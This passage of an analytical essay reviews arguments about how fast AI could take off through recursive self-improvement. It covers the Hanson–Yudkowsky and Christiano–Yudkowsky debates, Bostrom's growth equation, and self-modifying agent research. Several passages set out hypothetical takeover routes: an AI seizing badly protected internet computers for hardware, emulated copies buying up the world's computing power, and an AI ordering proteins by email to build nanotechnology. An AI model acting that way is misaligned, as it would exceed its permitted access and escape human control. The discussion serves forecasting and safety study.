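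Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed first about whether progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. Hanson argued that smarter creatures can make any given improvement more easily, but that people try the easy, valuable ones first, and the two effects offset each other. He added that big, easy wins are very rare. Yudkowsky described the history of AI as a few big wins among a great many useless failures, and listed five wins, including neural networks. On 10 September, Hanson proposed a test. If half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and a beginner who had mastered that page could program AI almost as well as the experts. Hanson considered this plainly untrue and concluded that progress depends on many small insights that take years to learn.

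The test is weaker than it looks, because a field can depend both on a few large ideas and on many small pieces of knowledge about how to use them. Newton's laws of motion were a very big insight and fit on a page, but a rocket engineer has to know much more. A seed AI would also need the small pieces of knowledge, so Hanson's point still matters.

One of Yudkowsky's five big wins was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. It was the closest thing to a seed AI at the time, because its rules of thumb could modify themselves. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson Lenat drew from it: researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. Lenat's next project, Cyc, tried to do that. In 2002, Yudkowsky gave another explanation for why almost nobody had built on EURISKO: its code was not public, its design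 was too complex to copy in an afternoon, and researchers treated it as a failed theory instead of a useful tool. He also accepted that Lenat's results might have been mildly exaggerated.

EURISKO at least shows that a program can modify its own rules without taking off. Later events partly support both sides. Neural networks, which were already on Yudkowsky's list, became the basis of today's leading systems, so large gains were still to come. But those networks had to learn from vast amounts of text. Lenat was right that an AI needs an enormous number of small facts, though developers found a way for it to pick them up automatically.

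Yudkowsky and Hanson next disagreed about whether human culture already improves itself. Yudkowsky argued that evolution shapes people from outside ("A" is optimised by "B"), while a seed AI optimises itself ("C" is optimised by "C"). Hanson replied that human genes had hardly changed in 50,000 years but culture had, and that a culture can change itself by deciding what to teach its children. Yudkowsky's later distinction between weak and strong self-improvement is a better answer than the one he gave at the time, since the brain stays the same while knowledge grows. But the distinction isn't sharp, because writing, mathematics and computers have all improved how people think without any change in the brain.

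They also argued about sudden jumps in history. Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a very sharp event after a long period of stability. Hanson answered that such events were sudden only compared with a million years. He said they changed the rate of growth rather than the level, and that the number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

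A jump in growth rate is very different from a jump in size. If a population that had doubled every 10,000 years began to double every 100 years, its growth rate would have jumped a hundredfold, but ten years later it would be only 7 percent larger. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up again, but he saw no support in history for "AI gods in a few weeks". This was his best point in the exchange, though it doesn't rule out very fast change. If the new doubling time were one week, a jump in the growth rate alone would bring a thousandfold increase in ten weeks, which has no close precedent in history.

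Hanson had also argued that growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together rather than a single creature improving itself. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of easy, valuable improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might not find the main breakthrough for a long time, while people added computers and kept adjusting the code. Once it did, he said, its rise would be like that of the Cro-Magnons. He did not separately address the social point, which became central when the two men debated again in 2008.

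### Programs that now rewrite themselves

Several recent programs do some of what Yudkowsky described. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new program tests each change instead. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round, an agent from a growing archive reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

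After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. The changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. The researchers also tried a version in which the original agent made every change, so that better coding could not lead to better changes. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that better coding did lead to better changes in the full system.

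Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. Language models propose changes, and an automatic scorer selects which versions to keep. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scorer. AlphaEvolve closely resembles Yudkowsky's early seed AI, which he expected to work on small parts with scores from its programmers. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system made one important operation in the company's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their training time by 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this is a small case of recursive self-improvement. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

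Google DeepMind (2026) reported a year later that its engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve to help design the company's AI chips. The system also helped find better rules for managing fast-access memory in two days. Similar work had taken people months, so this was a large gain in speed, but only on one kind of task.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own code but not the procedure that determined what they worked on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can edit that procedure too. It did about as well as the older system at coding, and much better at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. On those two tasks, it did not significantly beat a version of the older system that people had adapted by hand.

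The researchers then tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took the part that makes changes, which had already learned from the paper and robot tasks, and had it improve an agent that graded mathematics solutions. In 50 rounds it produced much better graders, while the untrained version made little or no progress. Of these results, this is the closest to what Yudkowsky meant by strong self-improvement, but the researchers say it does not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

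| Program | What it can change | What stays fixed | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own tools and working methods | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing agents | SWE-bench from 20% to 50%; Polyglot, another coding test, from 14.2% to 30.7% |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Programs that people give it, including code used to train Gemini | The scorer, and the Gemini models until their next training run | 1% off Gemini's training time; 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
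| Hyperagents (2026) | Its tools, its methods and its procedure for improving itself | The language model and the tests, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing agents | Polyglot from 8.4% to 26.7%; robot task score from 0.060 to 0.372 |

Other successors change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how promising its descendants are. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares existing records from different tasks and family lines to provide better evidence for each change without extra testing. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves the evaluators along with the agents.

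In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, a fixed language model does most of the reasoning. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is mostly weak self-improvement, in which a constant intelligence builds better tools. Changing the model can improve results a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model into their best SWE-bench agent, its score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent without further self-modification.

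### Why a new generation needs a training run

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could find the code behind a weakness and rewrite it. A language model's abilities depend instead on billions of numbers set automatically during training. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and a capable model can read it easily, but it contains almost no information about why the model is good at one subject and poor at another. Today's models can also explain how neural networks work and write code to train them. These abilities fall well short of Yudkowsky's fourth stage, but they show that knowing the architecture, in the ordinary sense, has not set off the snap he predicted.

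A better training method therefore helps only after someone has trained a new model with it, and in 2025 that training took about three months for the most advanced systems. Forethought estimated how much this delay would slow a software-only intelligence explosion that starts once AI has taken over all AI research. In its simple model, software at first improves about ten times faster than it did in 2025, then faster and faster until the equations reach infinity. The table's first column shows how many times software efficiency has to double before the pace of progress doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration.

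| Doublings needed to double the pace | Months to infinity without retraining | With a first training run of 30 days | With a first training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also assumes that software initially improves more than twice as fast. All three cases would finish within eight months without retraining, but only the most extreme would finish in less than a year if the first run took 100 days. Forethought's own central estimate is about five doublings, so acceleration would be slower than in any row of the table.

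The delay would be smaller if developers shortened their training runs gradually as progress sped up. They could use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought calculates that the pace would then double after about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration would take only about 20 percent longer. Retraining would slow a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one, because developers would have had no time to shorten their runs beforehand.

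Some improvements, such as better tools and more efficient ways of running a model, need no training run. Forethought left these out of its calculation but accepts that large enough gains from them could still allow a very fast takeoff. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved only in this way. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the abilities of the underlying language model limited how much the system could improve. They suggested letting a future version rewrite its own training code, but left that out of their experiments because training a new model takes so much computing power.

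## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

Slow training runs limit how fast an AI can improve, but one company could still get far ahead if nobody else could copy what it had learned. Hanson touched on this in 1998, when he argued that whole economies improve together. He and Yudkowsky debated it in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

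Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project, starting with modest resources, could build an AI that outgrew the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours. He remarked that most critics objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place.

Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10 percent. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that few developments in history would compare with it.

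### The jump from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence was that a fairly small biological change had produced an enormous change in ability. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. Natural selection made this change without foresight and under roughly constant pressure. Yudkowsky argued that if brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, each stage should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

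He explained the apparent jump as a cascade, in which each improvement opens the way to others. He guessed that the ability to model other individuals helped human ancestors model themselves, which led to language, then politics, and then strong selection for outwitting rivals. He saw the same pattern in farming, which led to trade and records, then writing, and also to cities where some people could spend their lives thinking about one subject.

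This is decent evidence against steeply diminishing returns below human level. It is weaker evidence about returns above that level, and because the change took a few million years, it doesn't directly support a takeoff of weeks. Yudkowsky argued that AI could advance faster by acquiring more hardware. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, he wrote, but a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

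In his example, an AI needs fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over badly protected computers on the internet, or rents more from a cloud company. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make the AI only ten times faster, cutting the fifty years to five. That would be a big gain but not a hard takeoff, which would require the extra computers to set off further self-improvement as well.

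### The nuclear chain reaction

Yudkowsky compared that further self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his team built from graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from each splitting atom that go on to split another.

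On 2 December 1942 the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in stages. After each pull, the radiation rose and then levelled off. The last pull, of twelve inches, took *k* to 1.0006, and the radiation began to double every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, or fourteen doublings, which is a 16,000-fold increase. If *k* had been 0.9994, each neutron would have led to about 1,700 neutrons in total and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky argued that a change of about a tenth of 1 percent in the design separated these two results. The threshold is the same as in his Transcend Point of 1998.

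The reactor also shows how much the speed of growth depends on the generation time. When *k* is 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double. In Chicago that took two minutes, because the reaction depended partly on neutrons that are released late. Yudkowsky noted that with the same *k*, a sphere of plutonium that didn't need the late neutrons could double its output in a tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster.

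Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. One splitting atom is much like another, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same code twice. It has to keep finding new ones, so its *k* could rise or fall at every step, and self-improvement that started well could still die out.

### Would a smooth takeoff need a coincidence?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI would either stall or explode, with anything in between very unlikely. He wrote that brains had improved at a steady or slightly rising rate under constant natural selection, and that human knowledge had then grown exponentially or a little faster while brains stayed the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would use its knowledge to improve the intelligence that produced it.

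He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest collects $30 over three years, while one who reinvests it in more bonds gets exponential growth. Adding such a loop to a process that already grows exponentially should produce much faster growth, unless the process runs out of improvements, as EURISKO did. A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

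Simple equations don't support this. Suppose an AI improves at a rate proportional to the square root of its ability. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the AI becomes a thousand times as capable in about 75 years, and its growth never stalls or explodes. Something similar happens in a wide range of cases, whenever the rate of improvement rises with ability but less than proportionally.

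In a better version of the argument, Yudkowsky said that machines could improve at almost any speed, but only a narrow range of speeds would seem gradual to people. If the first doubling in the example took a day, the 75 years would become 75 days.

Christiano answered this version in a long written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that AI will overtake people at improving AI when it does the work about as fast as they do, and asked why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. He compared this to human culture, which he said overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory that happened, and doubted that anyone could measure the pace of AI progress well enough to identify such a point.

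Christiano's reply removes much of the coincidence, because if AI takes over the work gradually, a takeoff starts at the human pace and speeds up from there. The reply is weaker if the AI can't do some essential part of the work until late, because people would set the pace until it could. Yudkowsky expected something like this second case, with the real explosion coming when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook on it.

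### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from the history of economic growth, which he saw as a series of modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time, separated by rare, sudden changes to a faster mode. The doubling times below are rounded.

| Mode | When it began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human foraging | About 2 million years ago | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | About 10,000 years ago | About 900 years |
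| Industry | About 200 years ago | About 15 years |
| Next mode, as Hanson forecast it | Likely within a century | A week to a month |

Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Speedups of the same size would shorten a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months, a little slower than Hanson's forecast. He expected the change to take a few years at most. In a later restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he put it at roughly a decade and added that another jump to an even faster mode might plausibly follow within a year or two.

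Hanson was therefore forecasting extremely fast growth, since an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He doubted only that a single AI would produce this growth, though people sometimes remember him as the debate's sceptic.

The forecast rests on very few cases. Hanson himself put the chance that the next change would not fit the series at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky objected that every growth rate in the series came from human brains running at the same speed, so the pattern might not hold if something else did the thinking. He pointed out that house prices had also risen for a long time before they fell. Hanson replied that economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades on many different cases, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas of his own that few other people had used.

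Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when an innovation changes the process of improvement itself, as sex changed evolution and writing and science changed human thought. Hanson then tried to test this, arguing that if it were true, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with such innovations. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two coincided with one. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but it hardly helped farmers and is very unlikely to have caused the change. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

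Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. A new kind of wolf might use 10 percent more energy and be 20 percent better at hunting. If the amount of prey is fixed, the better wolves replace the old ones and there are fewer wolves than before. The example is fair, but it left Yudkowsky without a test of his own. Hanson said he couldn't see how anyone could have much confidence in ideas that had no usable connection to the historical record.

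### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson considered these almost ideal conditions for an UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted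 that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users collects over time.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse with a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains unchanged, so Yudkowsky called the project insufficiently recursive. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson objected that "insufficiently recursive" made no sense under Yudkowsky's own definition, by which a process either feeds back into its own growth rate or doesn't.

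The missing quantity is *k* from Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, which here means the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before. If a 10 percent improvement in the tools makes the team only 1 percent better at improving tools, *k* is about 0.1, and all the later rounds together add about a ninth of the original gain. An AI that does nearly all of its own research could have a much higher *k*. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that speed up a small part of the work, but weak evidence about AI that does most of it. His failure is still evidence against the idea that having the key insights first is enough to stay ahead.

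### Brain emulations and a one-year lead

Hanson thought the next growth mode would most likely come from brain emulations. An emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to work, talk and learn as that person would. He guessed that emulations were two to six decades away and would arrive before hand-coded AI.

In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups try to emulate a brain once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their failures what to avoid. When one group succeeds, its emulation is too expensive to be useful, so it looks for ways to cut the cost. Large savings are easy to find at first and then get harder. Meanwhile, news of the success brings enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals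 to catch up quickly and didn't see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would also want to sell emulations as soon as they cost less than human workers, and selling them would give away more of its secrets.

Carl Shulman, who later worked with Bostrom on related questions, disagreed. In his guest post *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he argued that a project could start an intelligence explosion once it could emulate its own engineers and run them faster than human speed. In the comments on Hanson's post, he described a project that copies a few loyal experts until it has millions of workers who share its aims, compared with the thousands of people in the world who previously had the right skills. The copies buy up much of the world's computing hardware and improve their own software. Shulman added that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months,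 which might be long enough for this to happen.

Hanson replied that a profit-seeking company would choose people for their skills rather than their loyalty. He also doubted that copies would stay united, since twins fight and political movements split into factions. He told Shulman that his comments read like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman answered that the project could regularly restore its emulations from saved copies and test them for changes in their aims.

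Hanson's two main numbers, a one-year lead and an economy that doubles every month, are awkward to combine. A one-year lead is small when the economy doubles every fifteen years, but with monthly doubling, a project one year ahead on the same path would be about 4,000 times larger than its closest rival, because a year contains twelve doublings. Hanson avoided this result by assuming that fast growth begins only after emulations have become cheap and several groups are selling them. If the leader could start growing privately at the new pace during its year alone, his own figures would lead to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

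### Whether improvements spread

Hanson listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest, including unequal resources, a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and early wins that make later ones easier. The gap narrows when information leaks, competitors use the same standards, or they need to buy from each other. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added a few, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own growth. They disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI.

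Hanson argued from history that the gap between winners and losers depended on how easily innovations spread. The form of life that exists today seems to have wiped out all trace of any others on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, because their innovations could hardly spread to rivals. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so the gaps were much smaller.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be more like the first case. In 2008, AI programs had such different designs that none could use what another had learned, though they shared raw data and a few general algorithms. He expected improvements to stay in the program that made them, where they would build on one another. AIs clever enough to translate improvements between designs would already be able to do AI research, so the takeoff would have started by then.

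This part of his argument has not held up well. Most of today's leading language models use the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. A method that improves one model often improves another, researchers move between companies, and developers can train one model on another's answers. But companies keep their training methods and the parameters of their best models secret, so some improvements stay within the company that made them.

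Yudkowsky's second argument didn't depend on secrecy. Even if AIs traded every improvement with each other, they couldn't install them in a human brain. People would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt new technology. A takeoff spread across the whole economy could therefore leave humanity behind. Hanson expected laws and the self-interest of the powerful to give people some protection, as they had in the past.

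### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky took DeepMind's Go programs, including AlphaGo Zero in 2017, as evidence for his view, because a single laboratory had moved far ahead of the trend in how well computers played Go while adding very little to earlier AI methods. Hanson answered that year that a program for one game needs few tools, while general intelligence needs a great many.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated the jump. Until DeepMind became interested, individual programmers had written the best Go programs. He argued that when a large, well-funded team enters a neglected field, it makes several years of progress at once. He did not expect this at the frontier of general AI, where many companies would already be spending heavily and have found the easy improvements.

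DeepMind's lead was also brief. DeepMind published its method, and in 2018 Facebook released a program based on it that beat top professional players. AlphaGo Zero supports Hanson's side on whether a lead lasts, though DeepMind chose to publish and a company in the middle of a takeoff might not.

### The slightly worse AI

Christiano turned his view into a general argument in an essay of 2018, which Yudkowsky and Christiano quote and discuss at length. It runs roughly as follows:

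1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already change the world radically, with growth and military power almost as great.
3. Investors will see this coming. If a company could raise a sum of money to train an AI able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier for one that merely transformed it, and made huge profits in the meantime.
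4. The incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that is already changing very fast, where it has much less of an advantage.

He made this measurable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate, so the world would see a clear economic signal before the one-year doubling.

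Under this definition, Hanson's forecast could describe either a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose the economy's doubling time falls from 15 years to one month by the same percentage each year. If the fall takes ten years, output doubles over a four-year period first, and the takeoff is slow. If it takes two years, no such period comes first, and the takeoff is fast. Hanson's 2008 estimate of "a few years at most" could therefore mean a fast takeoff, and his later figure of roughly a decade could mean a slow one.

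Yudkowsky accepted the first step of Christiano's argument but rejected the second. He argued that an AI with 95 percent of the technology might not have even a tenth of the effect. His examples were that no earlier digital currency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees haven't made it a tenth of the way to the Moon. Fermi's reactor was slightly below the threshold an hour before crossing it, but that gave people little warning.

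Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so they will build in any very valuable general ability as early as they can, even in a weak form. Yudkowsky replied that a small evolutionary change had still had enormous effects, which shows that such changes exist. Christiano's explanation is a reason to expect fewer surprises from engineering than from evolution, but it can't rule them out.

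Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone could use the slightly worse AI. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold it back. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little if approval still takes many months. World output might therefore grow at its usual 5 percent or so until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano thought some countries would let companies build factories, robots and data centres. He considered it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. As of the end of 2026, it has not done so.

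Christiano applied the same reasoning to the speed of self-improvement. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off first. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He expected takeoff from that point to take roughly a year rather than weeks.

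He also said he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to, because all the delayed progress could arrive at once. A law or company policy that kept capable AI out of research for several years could have this effect by accident.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's predictions about coding assistants were easier to check. In 2021 Christiano expected bad assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and expected programming to become much faster well before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. The assistants have since improved through many versions, and programmers use them widely. Christiano made the more specific forecast and was right, though Yudkowsky's theory was mostly about what happens later.

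### How large a lead is

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models close to the best available, and the best downloadable models are some months behind. No project has outgrown the rest of the world, and none of the leaders started with modest resources, since training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips. So far, this is much closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky was more accurate about how AI would work. Hanson had praised Lenat's Cyc, which people filled with facts by hand, but progress came from a few general learning methods and a lot of computing power.

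Released models don't show the whole gap, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released. The size of a few months' lead would also be very different during a takeoff. The table shows how far ahead a company would be if it stayed three months ahead of a rival on the same path.

| Time for AI capability to double | Leader's advantage over a rival three months behind |
|---|---|
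| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead is a minor commercial advantage at the top of the table and an overwhelming one at the bottom. If a takeoff lasted three years, rivals would have time to copy the leader, hire its staff or buy its products, as they do now. If it lasted only two weeks, the leader would finish before its rival began. Hanson could therefore be right about how quickly ideas leak but wrong about the outcome, because leaks limit a lead only if they happen faster than the leader improves.

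## Bostrom's growth equation of 2014 and the returns to AI research

How quickly a leading AI improves depends on how much work goes into improving it and on how difficult that work is. Bostrom combined the two in a simple equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work that goes into a system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a team doubles its effort but its AI becomes twice as hard to improve, progress continues at the same rate.

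Bostrom called the equation qualitative because nobody had settled how to measure intelligence, design effort or recalcitrance. It is close to a definition, since the only way to find a system's recalcitrance is to divide the effort by the resulting progress. Any history would fit it, so forecasters need a separate reason to expect recalcitrance to rise or fall.

### The crossover

Bostrom defines a takeoff as beginning when an AI matches a representative adult who has the information and technology of a developed country in 2014, and ending when the AI is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He divides takeoffs into three classes, which differ in how much time people have to respond. A slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, leaves time to train experts and negotiate treaties. In a moderate takeoff, over months or years, people can use existing institutions but can't build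 new ones. In a fast takeoff, over minutes, hours or days, people can rely only on preparations they made earlier.

During the takeoff, the AI may begin to do most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom called the crossover. Doubling the AI's ability adds 1 percent to the total effort if it does 1 percent of the work, but 90 percent if it does 90 percent. He expected effort to grow even before the crossover, since a promising project attracts money and researchers.

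Bostrom worked through an example of what might follow. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence and *c* the outside effort that goes into improving it. At first the AI contributes almost nothing, *c* is constant, and *I* doubles every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, in proportion to 1/*I*. Bostrom assumed that it would keep falling in this way, and that the AI's own effort would equal its intelligence. Total effort is then *c* + *I*, and dividing this by 1/*I* gives

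d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

At the crossover, *I* equals *c*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the AI is a thousand times as capable just before 18 months have passed. At 18 months its capability becomes infinite in the equation, so this is another case of singular growth. It is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, although the AI goes from a hundred times to a thousand times as capable in about a week. Bostrom offered this case only as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop the growth.

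The result depends almost entirely on what happens to recalcitrance. The table changes only recalcitrance in the example, starting from the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps falling as the AI improves (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

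The first doubling after the crossover would be weak evidence of which row of the table applied, because the three doubling times differ by only a factor of two.

Recalcitrance falls in Bostrom's example because he assumes that steady effort produced the past doublings. But chipmakers didn't hold their effort steady. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite studies of industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady growth took more and more research. If effort had grown as fast as capability, recalcitrance would have been constant, and the natural forecast would be the 13 years in the second row.

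### Why Bostrom expected low recalcitrance

Hardware was another reason Bostrom thought an AI would be easy to improve at around human level. A company whose human-level program ran on a personal computer could expand it thousands of times over for a million dollars, though a program that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more to expand. Custom chips might add a further tenfold to hundredfold gain.

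Bostrom also argued that an AI could improve quickly by gaining knowledge. He imagined one that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Its speed might make up for how little it knows, so that it is roughly equal to an adult overall. Within a few weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress, and would then know far more than any person.

He was less sure about algorithms. If everything else were ready and only one insight were missing, an AI might jump past human level when somebody found it. Or an AI might have a specialised part and a general reasoning part, and use whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part scores 50 on some scale, and the general part scores 10 but doubles every month. The AI's performance stays at 50 for more than two months, then starts doubling every month, although the pace of the work hasn't changed.

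Bostrom accepted that such a fast change had no precedent in history. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's guide to the chapter, he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he couldn't exclude a slow one.

Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion raised a good objection to the arguments from hardware and knowledge. Computers and the internet are useful to an AI at every level, so developers would probably have exploited both long before AI reached human level. Language models did learn from a large part of the public internet while they were still much weaker than people at most skilled work, and the leading developers already use so many chips that none could buy a thousand times more at short notice. One reader also noted that the example of the two-part AI explains how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but does not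 show that it would be low.

Another reader found the argument about effort too vague. Many projects attract more money and staff as they succeed without outgrowing the rest of the world. Bostrom gave no figure for how much the effort would grow or how capable an AI would be at the crossover. Without either figure, his argument could apply to almost any promising technology.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

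Yudkowsky (2013) had asked much the same question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, while waiting for Bostrom's book to appear. An AI can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky asked how much intelligence each round of this investment would return. In Bostrom's terms, the reinvested intelligence is optimization power, and poor returns are high recalcitrance.

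Yudkowsky described three possible answers, using *k*, the multiplication factor from his comparison with Fermi's reactor:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each extra gain takes exponentially more work. If an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, it gains about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the next return by only about 0.00001. A million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, and AI would not be worth its cost for most skilled work.
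- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and the economy's growth rate rises smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with fast reinvestment).** The AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. By the time the quick improvements run out, it is intelligent enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories by email and use them to build nanotechnology.

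To support the third answer, Yudkowsky relied mainly on the evidence from human evolution that he had used against Hanson in 2008. Bostrom relied more on thought experiments about what an AI could exploit once it reached human level. Neither had measured what a given amount of AI research produces.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which historical facts would prove it wrong. Economists already had a method for part of this, because they had spent years measuring how much more research each industry needed to sustain its growth.

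### A number for diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to AI software in their 2025 Forethought study of a software intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms and data without new chips. Cunningham also lists the name "software-only singularity" for this idea.

The central quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it gets the same results from half the computing power. Suppose developers have put 1,000 researcher-years into AI software. If the next 1,000 make it twice as efficient, *r* is 1. If they make it four times as efficient, which is two doublings, *r* is 2.

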